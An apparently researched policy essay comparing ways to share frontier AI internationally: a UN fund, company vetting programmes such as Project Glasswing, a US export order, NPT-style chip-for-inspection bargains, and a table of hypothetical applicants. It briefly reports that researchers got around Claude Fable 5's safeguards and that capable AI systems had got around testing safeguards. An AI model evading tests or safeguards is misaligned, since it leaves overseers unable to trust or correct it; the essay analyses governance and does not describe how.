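Supporters of the plan can reply that small models for local needs add little risk, which seems right for most projects. A model that answers questions about cassava in Yoruba is not much use to a terrorist, who could already download a stronger general-purpose model. Someone with enough money could also rent chips from a commercial provider without applying to a UN centre.

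But a model's size is an unreliable guide to how dangerous it is. A specialised drug discovery model could also come up with dangerous chemicals, and it may need much less compute than a frontier model. The vaccine team's model could also be small, but if its training data showed which changes help a virus escape antibodies, it might be more useful to an attacker than a much larger model trained on ordinary text. The network would offer data and computing power for this kind of health research.

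A well-funded pool would not necessarily be limited to small models either. Suppose the fund had $3 billion to divide among the 92 vulnerable countries and spent half on chips at $34,000 each. Each country's share would buy about 480 chips. If 15 neighbouring countries pooled theirs, they would have about 7,200. Running at 40% of an H100's rough speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the pool would perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Belfield estimates for GPT-4 in

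2 × 10²⁵ / (7,200 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 7 million seconds

or about 80 days. The pool would have to turn away every other user for those 80 days, and the result would still be far behind today's frontier. Yet as training became more efficient, a rule that simply exempted "small and medium-sized" models would gradually cover more capable ones.

The added risk is probably low for now, mainly because good open-weight models already exist and most applicants will want to do something harmless. The network could deal with most of the remaining risk fairly easily by asking every user to apply through a recognised institution, keeping records of large training runs, and requiring biosafety or chemical-safety approval for the few projects that need it. A farming co-operative would then have little extra paperwork, while the vaccine team would have to show the approvals it already needs for its laboratory.

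Poorer countries would have a particular interest in such checks because they are less able to deal with an attack. According to Global Issues, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said at a briefing before the Bridgetown summit that high-income countries had 500 incident response teams and low-income countries had six.

### Whether a floor is enough

Some governments want much more than basic access. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in Bridgetown that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. CADE reported that the summary of the Geneva Dialogue also stressed the ability to develop, shape and govern AI, beyond merely having access to it. A country with a few hundred chips and a national strategy could adapt models to its own languages, but it would have almost no influence over what the leading developers build next.

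The UN's plan would also do little to reduce the dependence on foreign sellers that worries Abecassis and colleagues. If a seller withdrew its frontier service, a poorer country could fall back on older open models. That would protect the country if its hospitals could manage with them, but the older models would not replace the service it had lost.

The fund is also tiny compared with the industry. Its $3 billion target is about 0.3% of annual global spending on AI infrastructure, and would pay for only about half of the leading cluster that Abecassis and colleagues projected for 2026. Still, a larger fund that copied the frontier developers would be a poor use of aid in a country where many people lack reliable internet. Spending the same money on teachers, data and electricity would help more people, even if AI progress slowed.

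Even the modest plan may take a long time to produce results. In the Advisory Body's survey, only 21% of experts expected AI to make a major contribution to development goals in poorer countries within three years, compared with 46% for richer countries. About four in ten thought it would take at least ten years in poorer countries. The survey dates from 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI, but better models alone do not solve problems such as the lack of internet access in rural clinics.

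The Advisory Body thought the world might later need stronger institutions, with power to monitor AI and enforce rules, if the risks or opportunities grew. That was a fair position in 2024. The best models have since become much more capable, and the plan's main weakness now is probably that it treats access to them as optional. The fund could accept donated or discounted use of a frontier model, but the plan doesn't require any company to offer it.

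For many users, that access would be more useful than a share of a regional pool. The vaccine team could use a frontier model to read the literature and plan experiments, and keep the pool's chips for training on records that can't leave the country. The fund could strengthen its position by negotiating for dozens of countries at once and asking for a fixed price, several years of guaranteed service and notice before any withdrawal. The companies and the governments that regulate them would still decide which capabilities to include.

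## Access granted by companies and their governments

Companies already share frontier AI with users they choose and on terms they set, though the US government sometimes intervenes. There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, and Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that protect important software, illustrates its strengths.

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By early June those organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, and the company was inviting about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. EFAI, by comparison, will open at least four months after its launch, without a frontier model.

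### The case for leaving access to developers

A developer has usually tested its model for months before anyone else sees it, so it knows better than most outsiders what the model can do and which users might be dangerous. It can also change the rules quickly. In June, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a more restricted version of Mythos 5. Anthropic had a new filter ready within three weeks, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. A laboratory that needed its member governments to approve each important release would probably have taken longer.

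Companies also admit organisations one at a time, and can check a hospital or university directly without a treaty or a vote. The coalition projects admit countries, so a suitable hospital or university has to wait if its government hasn't yet qualified.

The best argument for access granted by companies is that only a developer at the frontier can give defenders a head start, which a shared laboratory a year behind could not do. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Glasswing as a way to let defenders fix flaws before attackers get similar models. Once attackers have those models, they may not need long to use them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in one test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows.

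### What users have to show

An ordinary customer's access depends mainly on location. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a list of the countries where they sell their services, and neither list includes China. Customers in the listed countries need little more than an account and a means of payment.

Anthropic offers them Fable, which runs on the same underlying model as Mythos. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation and block anything that looks like dangerous security work. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some harmless requests too. The blocking makes little difference to most scientists. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2, which is limited to vetted users, scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Researchers who study how viruses evade antibodies would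 probably be blocked much more often.

Anyone who needs more than this has to apply or buy a product with the stronger model inside. Anthropic's main routes in 2026 were:

| Route | What the user gets | What the user must show | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | A frontier model with strong safeguards | A supported location and a means of payment | Anthropic |
| Security product that runs on Mythos | Patches and alerts, with no direct access to the model | A contract for the product | Anthropic or the firm selling the product |
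| Verification programme | Fewer restrictions on security or biology work | Identity, purpose and suitable precautions | Anthropic |
| Project Glasswing | Mythos itself, for defending critical systems | Strict security controls | Anthropic, working with the US government |
| Government testing | Models and their safeguards before release | An agreement with Anthropic | Anthropic |

A security team applies to the Cyber Verification Program once for its whole organisation. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, the application includes details of the organisation and the applicant, a description of the team's work, and a statement that it has the right security controls. Independent researchers can also apply, but only for the defensive tier. Life scientists have a separate programme. It is unclear whether these checks would stop a determined impostor.

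OpenAI's rules are similar. Its less restricted service for life scientists is open to "select institutions" that already have a service agreement, and *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lists biosafety and security controls among the things OpenAI considers. *Trusted access for biology research* limits each customer to the work described in its approved application, which may include vaccine development.

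Price is a smaller obstacle than eligibility. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A vaccine team that gave it two million tokens of papers and got back 200,000 tokens of analysis would pay $24. Larger projects cost more. Anthropic gives some researchers free credits, based on scientific merit, likely impact, feasibility and biosecurity, but the credits do not cover models that are closed to the public.

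Privacy may be a bigger drawback. By default, Anthropic keeps what Mythos users send for 30 days to look for misuse. It plans to let some customers run the monitoring on their own systems. Until then, a foreign ministry would have to decide whether it wanted an American company to store descriptions of its weak points.

The security products avoid some of these difficulties. Since August, companies with an enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't ask the model to write an attack. This would suit a hospital that only wants safer software, but it is less useful to a government agency that wants to find out what attackers could do with the model.

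Government evaluators can get access to models before the public does. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute were among those who tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic has since promised its American government partners expanded early access to models that matter for national security.

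### Washington's part in the decision

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

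The order followed the Amazon report, in which Fable had identified several software flaws and shown how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. If this capability was the government's only concern, the order denied foreigners something they could already get by downloading Kimi K2.7. But the government's letter gave no details, so officials may have had other reasons.

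Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners", according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). Four days later the government lifted the controls altogether. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which foreign organisations could have Mythos.

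OpenAI came under similar pressure. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

The US government doesn't approve ordinary foreign customers, but it has had a say in who gets the least restricted models. In August, Anthropic was still expanding Glasswing together with the government. It is unclear whether officials could formally veto a foreign partner without issuing another order, but a company that had just been through the June shutdown would probably take an informal objection seriously.

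### ENISA's three-month wait

The early users of Anthropic's Mythos model were mostly American government agencies, companies and banks, though Britain's AI Security Institute could also test it, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was not among the first to get access, even though its work helping 27 countries defend their networks made it an obvious candidate.

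The June expansion took in organisations from more countries, including the rest of the Five Eyes, France, Germany, Italy, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report cited in Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*. ENISA received an invitation around the same time, after Commission officials met Anthropic executives in San Francisco.

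Before the EU could start, it had to set up internal procedures and security safeguards, according to it-daily's *Access to Offensive AI Model*. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cited a source as saying that the two sides still needed a framework for secure access. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reported that some Glasswing members kept access to the older Mythos Preview while the American order that followed on 12 June was in force, but ENISA was not one of them.

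On 10 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The confirmation came 93 days after Anthropic released the model to selected partners. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that ENISA still had no access to a newer version, Mythos 5.1.

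Neither of the reasons given fully explains the wait. The export controls lasted only 18 days, although Washington kept some influence over foreign access afterwards. The EU's preparations must have taken time, but *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA had already received GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work. ENISA could presumably have prepared for Mythos 5 before September too, unless Anthropic's requirements were much stricter. My best guess is that European paperwork and American caution both contributed to the delay, but I don't know how much each did.

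### Who learned first about the cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms.

Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to newer encryption standards, which the findings do not affect. The United States also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid and applied to algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Neither the companies nor the British agency saw an immediate threat to the public. It is unclear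 which other governments, if any, heard about the discovery before 5 December.

There are good reasons to tell very few people about an unrepaired weakness. But a bank in Jakarta may depend on the same algorithms as one in New York, and Indonesia had no part in deciding who should be told first. A government that learns early could also use the weakness to read other countries' messages before they switch algorithms. There is no public evidence that the United States has done so, but other governments will consider the possibility.

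The member governments of a shared laboratory could at least have agreed in advance on the order in which they would be told. They might well have chosen to tell a small group first, since telling 30 governments at once would make a leak much more likely.

### Open-weight models as the other route

A country that can't get vetted access, or doesn't want to ask for it, can download an open-weight model. The strongest are Chinese. Amazon released an American alternative, Ergo, on 1 December, but China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). In Europe, Mistral published Large 4, a model with a trillion weights, in late October.

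These models are still some months behind the best closed ones, though the gap varies a lot by task. Kimi K2.7 could repeat what Fable had done in the Amazon report, but Anthropic considers that routine security work, well short of what Mythos can do. On Amazon's coding test, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks, while the closed Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% but cost ten times as much.

Free models make a shared laboratory harder to justify. If European governments spent the €30 billion or more that Petropoulos and colleagues want, and the laboratory's best model was about as good as the leading Chinese one, its members would have paid for something close to what anyone could already download. They would still gain skilled staff, a model they had more reason to trust and a say in future development. But supporters of the joint projects should compare their plans with the best free model available at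 the time, rather than with having no access.

Downloading open weights is also an easy way to guard against an export order, though the copy gets older and its developer may stop publishing new models. Open weights give defenders no head start, since attackers can download them on the same day. If open models catch up with Mythos in three to six months, ENISA's 93-day wait took up at least half the time it might have had to prepare. A shared laboratory therefore makes most sense for capabilities that companies hold back, and less sense for everyday work that open models can do well enough.

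### Commercial power, appeals and guarantees

Vetting gives the companies power over other businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic also sells a security product that runs on Mythos, so a competing security firm may need Anthropic's permission to use the same model. This is a conflict of interest even if Anthropic treats every applicant fairly.

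Competition helps to some extent. ENISA already had access to two of OpenAI's models when Anthropic finally gave it access, and a firm that one company refuses can try the other. This protects reasonably well against a company that favours its own customers, but much less against a government that can give orders to both companies.

Applicants also have nobody to appeal to, as far as the published rules show. Anthropic chooses who receives its research credits "in its sole discretion", and applicants must accept the result. That is normal for a gift, but it would be harder to justify for a model that a country needs to protect its power grid. When a government decision went against Anthropic in June, the company complained that the government had given no details, and argued that decisions to block a model should follow a process that is "transparent, fair, clear". A refused applicant could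 reasonably ask Anthropic for the same kind of process.

The companies could set a deadline for decisions, briefly explain each one, and let an outside reviewer see the confidential file. They could do this without publishing detailed criteria, which could help impostors, and they would still be free, as they should be, to turn down customers they don't trust. These measures would be much cheaper than a new laboratory, and the companies should adopt them anyway.

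The hardest objection to answer is that this kind of access leaves countries dependent on those who grant it. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) calls guaranteed access to frontier AI crucial, but concentrates on securing access to foreign models because a successful European frontier project would be extremely expensive. A long-term contract would protect Europe if a company changed its mind, but it would have been little help on 12 June, when the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had to obey. Guaranteed access would also require a promise from the US government, which would probably want something in return.

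## Access in return for accepting inspection and limits

A government that guaranteed other countries access to frontier AI would probably ask them to limit what they do with it and to let inspectors check. The best-known bargain of this kind is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons can get help with nuclear energy. Several researchers have tried to adapt it to AI. Belfield's plan, one of the more detailed, would trade advanced chips for inspections of data centres.

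### The nuclear bargain

The NPT lets the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because each had tested one before 1967. These five countries must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promises not to build or acquire nuclear weapons and opens its nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's inspectors compare a country's records with the material they find, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits.

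In return, these countries keep the right to nuclear energy and may take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The IAEA also helps train their scientists and engineers. Members may export nuclear material and processing equipment to a country without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA's checks apply there. A country that breaks the rules can therefore lose its foreign supplies.

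The treaty promises less help than some members hoped for. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that the treaty does not oblige anyone to transfer technology, and that some states feel others have broken their promise not to restrict peaceful trade. A country can pass every inspection and still find no willing seller. Researchers also disagree about whether civilian help has made weapons easier to build.

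### Chips in exchange for inspection

Besides his allied partnership, Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, check that its members met them and help spread the benefits of AI. He also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members could not export large numbers of the most advanced AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. He takes this rule from the NPT's restriction on nuclear exports.

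To qualify, a government would have to regulate its frontier developers and track its chips. The developers would have to report large training runs in advance, assess the risks, protect the weights and let outsiders test each model before release. The usual threshold when he wrote was about 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MAGIC's limit. He expected governments to raise it over time so that it applied only to a few systems. Companies could keep training large models if they followed the rules, so a country would give up much less than under MAGIC.

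The agency's checks would become more intrusive over the years:

1. It compares the safety policies that companies publish with what they promised and with the findings of independent testers.
2. It monitors data centres remotely, for example by sending puzzles to random chips. A chip that is busy with an undeclared training run answers late, and the agency learns nothing about the content of the work.
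3. Its inspectors visit the largest data centres and examine random chips or racks to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring.

Sampling keeps the visits short and protects trade secrets, which matters because American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for fear of losing theirs. It can also be very effective. Suppose a developer has disabled the monitoring on a fraction *f* of its chips, and inspectors test *n* of them at random. The chance of finding at least one is

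P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the developer has tampered with 5% of the chips, testing 60 gives a 95% chance of catching it, even in a data centre with 100,000.

Inspectors can't sample a data centre they don't know about, so Belfield also wants a registry that follows each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. Reports from six companies, among them Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft, would be enough to start it. Chips could help to prove their location by answering a signal from a computer nearby. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that should be in Frankfurt but is really in Beijing, nearly 8,000 kilometres away, would answer about 80 milliseconds late. (He puts the delay at a few microseconds, which is far too low, but a longer delay makes the method easier to use.)

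A compliant country could buy as many advanced chips as it liked. One that broke the terms could not import more large shipments until it complied again. It would keep the chips it had, though future chips might contain a component that shuts them down unless the supplier regularly renews a digital certificate. Belfield thinks that losing access to new chips would be a serious penalty even without such a component, because a frontier developer falls behind within a few years if it can't buy the next generation.

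The reward looks too small for most countries. They would get permission to buy chips, but 10,000 of them at $34,000 each would cost $340 million. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could afford that, and Belfield names both as countries that might resent the restrictions. A poor country would lose nothing by giving up a frontier programme, because it was never going to have one, but it would also gain little unless the agency had money for the training and computing that Belfield mentions as possible benefits. He does not suggest that the agency let members use a frontier model. The university designing a vaccine would probably notice no change, since it could buy a modest number of chips without inspection.

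The penalty also has little force against the United States, which is home to Nvidia and most of the frontier developers. The agency could inspect American data centres only as long as Washington allowed it. China would probably not take part, because Belfield expects the members to be American allies. The Soviet Union, by contrast, helped draft the NPT. A country that lost access to American chips could turn to Huawei. Chinese chips are still scarce, but the penalty will weaken as China makes more of them.

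Belfield answers the charge of unfairness well by pointing out that the United States already restricts chip sales. Under his agreement, a country that the United States now refuses to supply would at least know what it had to do to qualify. But the agreement would only forbid sales to countries that failed inspection, without obliging anyone to sell to those that passed. The NPT has the same weakness. An AI treaty could avoid it by guaranteeing each compliant country a minimum number of chips or a fixed amount of time on a frontier model.

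### What to share at each level of risk

Such a guarantee would need to specify what the country gets. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides the possibilities into resources for building AI, use of finished systems, and money. It also separates three motives for sharing: promoting economic growth in poorer countries, helping those countries shape their own technology, and serving the sharer's foreign policy. The motive affects what to share. Money, for example, is the most flexible option but does little by itself to help a country build its own AI.

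Dennis and colleagues do not assign each option a risk level, but their discussion suggests roughly this order, from least to most dangerous:

| What a country receives | Main danger | Suggested approach |
|---|---|---|
| Internet infrastructure, and AI applications for development goals | Low | Start now |
| A share of AI profits or taxes | Disputes over who should distribute the money | A global fund, foreign aid or direct payments |
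| Use of an advanced model through a service | Customers misuse it | Restrict changes to the model and add stricter safeguards |
| Computing time in the cloud | Users train a dangerous model | Audit users and check what kind of computing they do |
| Chips to keep | The same, with less control for the supplier | Build controls into the chips, once researchers know how |
| Model weights | The supplier can't take them back | Begin with a controlled service instead |

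Cheaper subscriptions are probably the easiest improvement. In early 2025, sending a million tokens to a leading model and getting a million back cost about $18, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. A discount would add little risk, since the provider could keep all its safeguards. However, customers elsewhere might pretend to live in a country with the discount, and a company that is losing money may not want to cut its prices.

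Dennis and colleagues suggest that countries with frontier developers could make access conditional on joining international safety agreements. This might slow a race to build more powerful AI, because a country that expected a share of the benefits would have less to fear from coming second. But if the benefit were technology that narrowed the gap with the leader, a country that had considered the race hopeless might decide to enter it.

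They also worry about coercion. A supplier could insist that a recipient use only its cloud service, or withdraw help after hospitals and schools had come to rely on it. An agency like Belfield's would reduce this danger if a country could lose access only because of what the agency's inspectors found, and not because of a trade dispute. The supplier would have to accept that rule in advance, and the United States has shown little sign of wanting to.

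*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Oxford, combines redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It defines benefit-sharing as fair access "under conditions of safety", so limits on dangerous models are part of the idea.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) suggests that India's public supercomputers could host models in many languages and lend computing time to partner countries. It also suggests that developers could put patents on important techniques into a common pool, as drug companies have done with some medicines. It also calls for governments to commit to open-weight models at the New Delhi summit, which seems compatible with non-proliferation as long as they publish only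 models of modest capability.

Receiving access does not necessarily give a country any influence. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, and suggests that the United States might offer money or monitored use of private frontier models to countries that join a coalition on safe AI. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) calls for more, including a funded place for developing countries in the bodies that govern AI. Poorer countries will probably care most about influence while the inspectors' standards are being drafted, because those standards will determine who qualifies.

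### Whether inspection should come before a laboratory

Some campaigners for an AI treaty want governments to concentrate on inspection and consider a shared laboratory a distraction. They believe that AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will, which more research can't supply. They argue that if a catastrophe might be only months or years away, governments should agree now on red lines, meaning things that no developer may build or allow an AI to do, and then set up a body like the IAEA to verify compliance. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also warns that people will find it increasingly difficult to control AI in the coming years.

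On this view, any laboratory that could realistically be set up would do little for safety. If it trained its own models while the leading companies carried on, it would stay two or three generations behind and would not restrain them. If it only did safety research, the companies could ignore its results. An inspectorate already has some support from the industry, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called for international oversight at the New Delhi summit.

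Supporters of a laboratory could accept most of this and still object that inspection does not give countries access to AI. Even if red lines stopped every dangerous model, the same few companies would own the safe ones and could still sell or withhold them. A country that joined mainly to get better AI for its hospitals would have little reason to stay.

They could also argue that inspectors need somewhere to learn. An inspectorate would compete with companies for people who understand how frontier models are trained, and Belfield thinks it would need pilot projects to find inspection methods that don't leak secrets. A public laboratory could train inspectors and let them practise in its own data centre. The laboratory would not have to be at the frontier to do this, and a much smaller data centre than the one Petropoulos and colleagues want would probably be enough.

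The history of nuclear inspection partly supports the case for the laboratory. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, 11 years before the NPT, although the campaigners cite the two as an example of their claim that political agreement normally comes before the institution. The IAEA's statute put spreading the benefits of atomic energy at the centre of its work, and its early inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Countries got used to working together on something they wanted, and accepted stricter checks later. This is a reason to offer benefits early, although the IAEA did so without building a rival to the leading nuclear programmes.

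The campaigners are probably right about priorities if the main aim is to prevent a catastrophe, but they have less to offer a government mainly worried about dependence. Inspection and a modest laboratory could also support each other, since the laboratory could accept inspection first and show private companies that it is bearable.

### What governments proposed in 2026

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries joined the European Commission in asking for tighter control of frontier AI. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that they were concerned because capable systems had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities.

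Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports three requests:

- Companies should test models before release, as a legal duty, and give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
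- UN members should consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI passes agreed levels of capability.

The body would do much of what Belfield wants from his agency. However, the statement offers countries help in judging frontier models, but no chips and no right to use the models. The leaders said that AI should not widen the gap between countries that benefit from it and those that don't, but they did not link this to the inspections. A country that accepted the inspections would therefore gain only safer AI, which would benefit countries that refused as well.

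The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when the statement came out, according to Stanciuc. Without the United States and China, the body would have no authority over most frontier developers. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he hoped to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, so some countries may not have signed because they prefer another forum.

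Finland, Germany and the Netherlands signed the call and helped launch EFAI with the Commission ten weeks later, so governments can evidently pursue both oversight and a laboratory. But the campaigners could reasonably complain that the laboratory has more than €1 billion, while the inspectorate is still a proposal for UN members to consider.

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which followed in November, commits its supporters to AI that is safe, secure and "widely available to all". That phrase is more generous than anything in the September statement, but it doesn't by itself entitle any country to chips or subscriptions.

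On 23 November, at the end of the Bridgetown summit, Guterres called on UN members to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to allAfrica, it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models. Countries would get support to implement these. That support could be valuable, since models perform worse and can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, and local testers are best placed to find the failures. But here too the help is mainly with safety. Guterres's proposed fund for AI capacity is separate, and he did not offer it in return for accepting the framework.

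Smaller countries may have more to bargain with than these texts suggest, because AI companies want their customers. In a video message to the summit, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before entering a market. By his count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* also suggests tying market access to global safety standards. This would reverse the nuclear bargain, with companies accepting limits and countries offering market access in return. It could work for the EU, whose market is too large for most developers to give up, but Barbados would need to act with many other countries.

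Mottley wants every sale to let the buyer cut off the model in an emergency. She agreed that her government should have such a "kill switch", and that a developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank. Both demands seem reasonable, and small countries that negotiated together, for example through the UN fund, could add them to the contract without waiting for a treaty.

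## Five applicants under each set of rules

Governments can agree to share AI without settling who in each country gets to use it. Five imaginary applicants make it easier to see how much each proposal has decided:

- **A malaria researcher at a Kenyan university** wants chips to train a model that predicts which parasites will resist a drug.
- **A start-up in Poland** wants chips to build speech recognition for Polish clinics.
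- **A physicist at a Chinese state university** wants a frontier model to help analyse data from a particle detector.
- **A health ministry** wants a model that can forecast medicine shortages. Its country belongs to the UN but has joined no AI project, treaty or alliance.
- **A vaccine scientist in the Netherlands** wants a frontier model's help in working out how a virus evades antibodies, which is dual-use research.

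Suppose the Netherlands and Poland have joined the middle powers' project, every country except the ministry's has signed up to MAGIC, and the AI companies sell their services in Kenya and in the ministry's country. "Admitted" means that the rules let the applicant in, though it may still have to wait. Published papers and open-weight models don't count, since anyone can download them. The last row is for EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers and already chooses among real applicants.

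| Scheme | Kenyan researcher | Polish start-up | Chinese physicist | Health ministry | Vaccine scientist | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI blueprint | Undecided: might join a programme | Admitted: research funds or rented compute | Undecided: might join a programme | Undecided: might buy model use | Undecided: might have to work in-house | The laboratory's leaders, or member governments for model releases |
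| EFAI | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Not yet public |
| Brundage's civilian project | Undecided: limited model use later | Undecided: depends on the EU's role | Undecided: depends on China's role | Undecided: weaker models later | Undecided: model use, perhaps with filters | Not specified |
| Belfield's allied partnership | Undecided: no promise of use | Admitted: model use | Refused | Undecided: no promise of use | Admitted: model use, limits unknown | The partnership or a licensed national body |
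| Forethought's project | Admitted: restricted model use | Admitted: restricted model use | Undecided: depends on China's record | Admitted: restricted model use | Admitted: model use, but no dangerous answers | Member governments, country by country |
| Middle powers' project | Undecided: perhaps as a research partner | Admitted: model use, probably through a licensee | Probably refused | Undecided | Admitted: model use, probably through a licensee | The founding governments |
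| MAGIC | Undecided: perhaps compute | Undecided: perhaps compute | Undecided: perhaps compute, no model use | Refused | Undecided: perhaps compute, no model use | MAGIC |
| UN network and fund | Admitted: compute, data and training | Probably refused | Probably refused | Admitted: training, perhaps funds for its country | Probably refused | The network's centres and the fund's board |
| Company access | Admitted: paid model use | Admitted: paid model use | Refused | Admitted: paid model use | Admitted: paid model use, with more after vetting | The company, sometimes with the US government |
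| EuroHPC | Refused | Admitted: free compute | Refused | Refused | Admitted: free compute | EuroHPC, the computing centre and outside experts |

Excluding EuroHPC, 23 of the 45 results are undecided. Belfield's other plan, which offers chips in exchange for inspections, has no row because it deals only with governments.

### Some unexpected results

The health ministry does surprisingly well under Forethought's plan. Its country could be in good standing without joining anything, which would let the ministry use the project's models. Under MAGIC, staying out would limit the country's supply of advanced chips. Forethought's rule seems fairer to a country that threatens nobody.

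The Polish start-up would be an insider in Belfield's partnership, which includes the EU countries. In Forethought's project, it would have the same restricted access as the Kenyan university, because Poland is not one of the nine founders.

The Chinese physicist can't buy an account from Anthropic or OpenAI, but Petropoulos and colleagues' CERN for AI blueprint does not clearly rule the physicist out. It lets universities from non-member countries join some programmes and tests only companies for ties to distrusted governments, so a Chinese state university could technically qualify. The laboratory would probably still refuse it, because the blueprint also warns against passing sensitive technology to geopolitical competitors. The health ministry is harmless, but it doesn't qualify because the exception for non-members covers only academic institutions and businesses. This looks like an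 oversight.

The vaccine scientist lives in an eligible country, but the CERN for AI laboratory would keep research on this subject in-house, so the scientist might have to leave the university to take part. A drug company might get access more easily, because Petropoulos and colleagues expect some pharmaceutical firms that need secure computing to invest at the start. A firm could then end up with computing time at the laboratory for work that a public university could not do there.

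Forethought's project would have trouble helping the scientist at all, because its models must be unable to help anyone make a biological weapon. The UN fund would probably say no because the Netherlands can afford its own chips. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only providers in the table with a procedure for this case.

### Admitting countries and choosing people

Most of the proposals explain fairly carefully how a country joins. Forethought's treaty sets each group's equity to the percentage point, and the CERN for AI blueprint gives every applicant country a sponsor. But neither explains how a university department would get an account. It makes sense to start with governments, because they have to sign before there is anything to share. A model service with plenty of capacity might also not need to choose among users. But chips are scarcer, so somebody has to decide whether the malaria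 model or the speech model gets them first.

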